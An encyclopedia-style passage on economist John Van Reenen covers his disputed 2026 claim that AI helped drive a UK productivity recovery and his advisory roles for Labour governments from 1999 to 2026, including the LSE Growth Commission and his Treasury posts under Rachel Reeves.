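Van Reenen's most quoted remark on AI, that "we might be witnessing the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom," comes from a May 2026 article, *A more productive economy is being delivered under this Labour government*. He argued that British productivity had started to recover and gave most of the credit to the government's strategy of fiscal stability, investment and reform. He was not a neutral judge, because he had advised Reeves on that strategy.

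The article makes separate claims about whether productivity has risen and why. The first depends on how many people are working. Official statistics had relied on the Labour Force Survey, which is voluntary and which far fewer people have answered since the pandemic. Van Reenen preferred tax records, because employers must report everyone on their payroll. Over the six quarters to early 2026, the survey showed 377,000 more employees and the tax records showed 133,000 fewer, according to The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*. If the survey overcounts workers, estimates of output per worker based on it are too low.

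In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) calculated that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using the tax records, but by only 0.3% using the survey. The Office for National Statistics has since moved to a headline measure that gives similar results to the tax records.

The recovery is less impressive than it sounds, though, because productivity can rise even when growth is slow and jobs are being lost. Output rose by only 2.1% over the six quarters to early 2026, while the amount of labour fell by 0.3%.

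The evidence that AI caused the recovery is much weaker, and economists disagree about it:

- Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, found that information and communication made the largest contribution to productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, helped by new data centres. He thought Van Reenen could be right about AI, but that extra public investment and planning reform had been too small or too recent to explain much.
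- Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), from a blog by Bank of England staff, also found some signs of an AI effect in data on British industries.
- The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* found that productivity had improved throughout the economy, which doesn't look like an AI boom.
- The Week's *What’s driving the UK’s hidden ‘productivity boom’?* cites a *Financial Times* report that some of the biggest improvements were in accommodation, wholesale and retail, which are not leading users of AI.

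Growth in data centres is also different from AI making other workers more productive. Bloom and other economists, but not Van Reenen, asked about the second effect directly in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a recovery that began in 2024, and Van Reenen was right to use the word "might".

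The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to create jobs. Van Reenen's own evidence on technology and jobs is older. In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2014) found that, across 11 countries, industries that adopted computers faster shifted their hiring from workers with a mid-level education to highly educated ones. Their data end in 2004, and the paper is not a forecast about AI, which can also do some of the work of highly educated people.

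## Adviser to British governments, 1999–2026

Van Reenen first worked for a British government in 1999, during Tony Blair's first term, while he was teaching at UCL. His CV lists him as a policy adviser to 10 Downing Street on education, enterprise and tax in 1999–2000, and as a senior policy analyst in the Department of Health's strategy unit in 2000–01.

The tax work was close to his research. Britain introduced a research tax credit for smaller companies in 2000, the same year he, Bloom and Griffith circulated their estimates for nine countries. The timing suggests the research may have helped the case for the credit, but it doesn't show what he told Downing Street.

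Van Reenen's first year at the Department of Health was also the year of the NHS Plan, a ten-year programme that promised the health service more money in return for reform. Its targets included shorter waits, 7,500 more consultants and 20,000 more nurses. His part in the plan is unclear because his CV gives only his job title and dates. Hospitals later became one of his main research subjects, and his work on them includes a prize-winning paper on nurses' pay.

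He kept a looser connection with government while he ran the Centre for Economic Performance. He was an academic associate of the Treasury from 2003 to 2010 and sat on an Office for National Statistics board on productivity from 2003 to 2009. From 2006 to 2008 he was also on the executive committee of the Fabian Society, which is affiliated to the Labour Party. All his government posts have been under Labour.

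### The LSE Growth Commission

His most detailed advice came while Labour was out of power. He and Tim Besley, another LSE economist, chaired the LSE Growth Commission, a group of academics and business people who studied what Britain needed to grow over the next 50 years. The commission presented its proposals in January 2013 (LSE Growth Commission, 2013), and a book followed in September.

Britain's economy was still more than 3% smaller than before the 2008 financial crisis when Van Reenen, Besley and Miguel Coelho, who ran the commission's secretariat, wrote *The UK must reform its institutions* for Civil Service World in 2013. They nevertheless argued that since the late 1970s Britain had reversed a century of relative decline, thanks to more competition and the expansion of universities. They said the remaining problem was too little long-term investment in skills, infrastructure and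 innovation.

The commission blamed this mostly on politics. Ministers change jobs quickly, new governments scrap what the last one started, and civil servants can advise only the government of the day. A railway or power station takes longer to build than most ministers spend in office, so investors can't rely on a policy lasting. The commission proposed leaving the big choices to politicians but giving independent bodies a larger role in advising on them and carrying them out. Its model was the Bank of England, which had set interest rates without ministers since 1997.

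Several of the bodies it wanted now have close equivalents:

| Proposal in 2013 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| An Infrastructure Strategy Board to give Parliament independent advice on priorities | The government set up a National Infrastructure Commission in 2015, but it advised ministers. A body inside government replaced it in 2025. |
| An Infrastructure Planning Commission, able to share the gains from a project with people who would lose from it | No government created it. Ministers still make the final decision on most major projects. |
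| An Infrastructure Bank to share risk with private investors | The UK Infrastructure Bank opened in 2021 and became the National Wealth Fund in 2024. |
| A Business Bank that puts young and innovative firms first | The British Business Bank, which ministers had already announced in 2012, began full operations in 2014. It supports smaller firms more generally. |

The commission also wanted more competition between high-street banks, wider recruitment and stricter selection of teachers, and school inspections that took account of how well disadvantaged pupils did.

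The LSE Growth Commission says that policymakers acted on some of these ideas, "notably on infrastructure". Governments did create the institutions, but it's harder to show that the commission was the reason. Sir John Armitt, who had overseen the building of the London Olympic venues, proposed a similar infrastructure commission to Labour in September 2013. The bank wasn't created until eight years later. In its second report, published in 2017 after Van Reenen had left for MIT, the Growth Commission was still calling for one, according to LSE. Brexit finally made a bank urgent by ending Britain's access to most lending from the European Investment Bank.

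Van Reenen sat on two other commissions in these years. The City Growth Commission (2014–15), under the former Goldman Sachs economist Jim O'Neill, wanted large cities to have more control over their own taxes and spending. The Inclusive Prosperity Commission (2013–15) looked at how ordinary workers could get a larger share of growth. Ed Balls, then Labour's shadow chancellor, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, chaired it.

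### Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers

Labour returned to power in July 2024, and Rachel Reeves brought Van Reenen into the Treasury to chair her Council of Economic Advisers. The entry *Van Reenen, John, 1965-* in FRASER, an American central bank's online library, dates his appointment to 5 July, the day after the election, but takes this date from Wikipedia. In a parliamentary answer that September, *Treasury: Special Advisers* (2024), the minister James Murray confirmed that the council had four members.

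The Cabinet Office's *Special adviser data releases* (2025) lists them as Van Reenen, Anna Valero, Neil Amin-Smith and Spencer Thompson. Valero was Van Reenen's LSE colleague and frequent co-author. All four were special advisers, temporary staff who give ministers political help that permanent civil servants must not provide. Van Reenen was therefore formally a political appointee, although he had come from a university.

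He worked part-time, three days a week according to press reports. His full-time salary would have been £145,000 to £149,999, the highest rate among Reeves's advisers. At three days a week, he would have earned about £87,000 to £90,000.

In July 2025 the Guardian's *Rachel Reeves seeks economic heavyweights as advisers reduce roles* reported that Van Reenen would go from three days a week to one when he returned to LSE for the new academic year, and that Valero would leave. Eaton (2025) gave the same account in August in *Torsten Bell rises as Rachel Reeves reshuffles her team*, and added that Reeves would appoint new members to the council.

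### The unpaid growth adviser

On 1 September 2025 the Treasury announced that Van Reenen was the Chancellor's new adviser on economic growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor appoints growth adviser* (2025) describes him as a former chair of the council and refers to his "year" in that role. He chaired the council from 2024 until the summer of 2025. The end date is often given as 2026, probably because the two jobs are treated as one.

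The council continued without him, and David Sturrock joined it that October under HM Treasury's *Terms of reference* (2025) for Sturrock's appointment. Van Reenen did not hold the separate post of chief economic adviser to the Treasury, whose holder leads the department's own economists. Brian Bell got that job in February 2026, according to HM Treasury's *New chief economic advisor to the Treasury appointed* (2026).

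Van Reenen's new job was a direct ministerial appointment. The Cabinet Office's *Direct Ministerial Appointments* defines these as short-term advisory roles that ministers fill themselves. HM Treasury's *Terms of reference* for Van Reenen fit on one page:

- He would work one day a week without pay, from 1 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, with a possible extension.
- He would advise the Chancellor personally on growth, and help civil servants and special advisers prepare their own advice to her.
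- He could see relevant official and ministerial papers, in confidence.
- He had to declare his interests and follow the Treasury's measures for avoiding conflicts.

The Treasury used the same arrangement for several other advisers. The minister Dan Tomlinson named seven in a December answer, *Treasury: Public Appointments* (2025). They included Valero, who had returned in October as an unpaid adviser on industrial strategy. Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament the next month that only two of the seven were paid.

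### How the job ended

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and made John Healey chancellor in place of Reeves, as Marchant (2026) reported in *Reeves is out as Bell and McFadden keep jobs*. In August, City AM's *Lord O’Neill declines job in Burnham government* reported that Van Reenen and Valero no longer held government roles, but not when or why they left.

If that is right, Van Reenen left before his term was due to end on 1 September. The obvious explanation is that he left when Reeves did, though he may not have had to. A special adviser's job ends automatically when the minister leaves office, but he was no longer a special adviser. His terms described him as adviser to "the Chancellor of the Exchequer", without naming Reeves, so Healey might have been able to keep him. The Treasury doesn't appear to have announced his departure, and neither the exact date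 nor the reason is public.

### How much influence did he have?

The official documents show that he had access to Reeves and to confidential papers, but not what he advised or whether she followed his advice. HM Treasury's *Chancellor appoints Industrial Strategy adviser* credits Valero with extensive work on the industrial strategy and its plans for individual sectors, but mentions only Van Reenen's support for the government's "growth mission" when describing his work.

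Newspapers give more detail, but much of it comes from unnamed allies and officials with reasons to flatter or play down particular people. According to Eaton, Ben Nunn and Matt Pound, Reeves's media and political aides, led preparations for the 2025 spending review. This is some evidence against treating the review as Van Reenen's work, but it isn't conclusive, because the aides who managed the negotiation may not have supplied its economic arguments.

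His influence probably declined after the first year, if only because he was there less. Torsten Bell, a minister and former head of the Resolution Foundation, was helping to lead work on the autumn 2025 Budget. Starmer also hired his own chief economic adviser, Minouche Shafik, on the day Van Reenen's new post began, as Markson (2025) reported in *Starmer shakes up No.10 operation with Minouche Shafik and Darren Jones picks*. Reeves's allies told Eaton that she had wanted such an appointment, but a City AM column, *Keir Starmer has humiliated Rachel Reeves*, treated the appointment as a public demotion of the Chancellor.

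A well-known economist can also be useful to a politician without changing any policy. Before Burnham took office, reports that O'Neill and two other prominent economists were advising him helped calm bond investors. Alencar and Lyon (2026) report in *Where are Andy Burnham's economic advisers?* that by August none of the three had an official job, and some observers called the names "decorative". The comparison with Van Reenen is limited because he had a real post and real access. But his reputation was useful to Reeves whether or not she took his advice.

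### His advice and what the government did

Comparing Van Reenen's earlier publications with what Reeves did is another way to look for his influence, and the match is closest on public investment. He and Valero had written several papers about Britain's "chronic underinvestment" with Dimitri Zenghelis, a former Treasury economist. Soon after the election, Zenghelis told Commons, in *Ditch UK Debt Rule, But Borrow For Investment*, that the government should raise taxes, cover its day-to-day spending from revenue and borrow more to invest.

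Reeves's first Budget, in October 2024, did much of this. She raised taxes, mainly on employers, and changed the definition of debt in her fiscal rules, which let her plan about £100 billion of extra public investment over five years. She had promised before the election to borrow only for investment, so she didn't need Van Reenen for the idea, but he may have strengthened the case for going further.

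In 2025 the government passed a planning law to speed up housing and infrastructure, as part of its pledge to build 1.5 million homes. It didn't revive the independent planning commission that Van Reenen had proposed in 2013, but it adopted something like his idea of compensating people who lose from a project, by offering households near new pylons up to £250 a year off their electricity bills.

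The record on **innovation** is more mixed. In the 2025 spending review, the government planned to raise public research funding to £22.6 billion a year by 2029–30, and Reeves kept the research tax credits. Both measures fit the policy toolkit he had written with Bloom and Heidi Williams. But Reeves also kept the patent box, the tax break they had rated worst. They had recommended skilled immigration as a quick way to increase research. The government tightened the work visa rules in 2025 but also set up a small fund to attract leading researchers from abroad.

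The government did worst on stability, the commission's central recommendation. Reeves lasted two years, and the council lost its first chair after one year. Catherine Howard, Reeves's planning adviser, left after four months despite requests to stay, according to GB News' *Rachel Reeves handed major blow as key adviser LEAVES*.

### Was the growth policy working?

Some critics thought Reeves was too cautious. Days after the election, the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, complained in *Chancellor's growth mission risks being held back by lack of public investment* (2024) that she was keeping the previous government's fiscal rules. Her first Budget addressed part of that complaint. From the other side, the City AM column on Shafik's appointment argued that the government had failed on both growth and the public finances, and that taxing business had kept inflation high.

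Others doubted that Labour had a clear plan at all. The political scientist Ben Ansell (2025), in *Grasping for Growth*, asked whether the party had a theory of growth, and warned that politicians' economic interventions often have no effect. Lee (2026), in *What is the Burnham-Healey theory of economic growth?*, recalled putting the same question to 13 leading economists in 2024 and getting no consistent answer, but he thought that Reeves had slowly developed a theory in office. The criticism is awkward for Van Reenen because his job was more or less to supply such a theory.

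In September 2025 Reeves argued in her own defence that Britain had become the fastest-growing economy in the G7 group of large rich democracies. This was true of the first half of that year, but six months is too short to show much. Two months later the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, cut its forecast for productivity growth to about 1% a year.

Each side can cite figures for 2026 in its favour. Output per worker has recovered if workers are counted from tax records, but total output has grown by only about 1.4% a year. Valero and Van Reenen, both former advisers to Reeves, were two of the three economists who calculated the recovery.

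By August the outlook had worsened. City AM reported slowing growth and fears of higher interest rates, and economists thought the government had probably used up some of the £22.7 billion margin it had in March for meeting its fiscal rules. Healey still kept to much the same course. The Institute for Government's *John Healey’s speech* called the change of chancellor "more continuity than change".

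Many economists still see the obstacles that the LSE commission described. For *Results from the UK growth survey 2026*, Lawrence, Serôdio and Stubbs (2026) asked over 100 economists and policy experts what Britain should do to boost growth. Their summary of the replies lists too little housing, poor transport and a lack of energy and grid capacity as the biggest constraints. Many of these could be removed without more public spending, which suggests that the 2025 planning law left much to do.

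It is therefore hard to credit Reeves's strategy with much of the productivity recovery, although Van Reenen did so in May 2026. Most of the extra investment and the planning changes came too late to have caused the recovery, and his own study of tax credits found that research spending takes years to respond fully to a policy.
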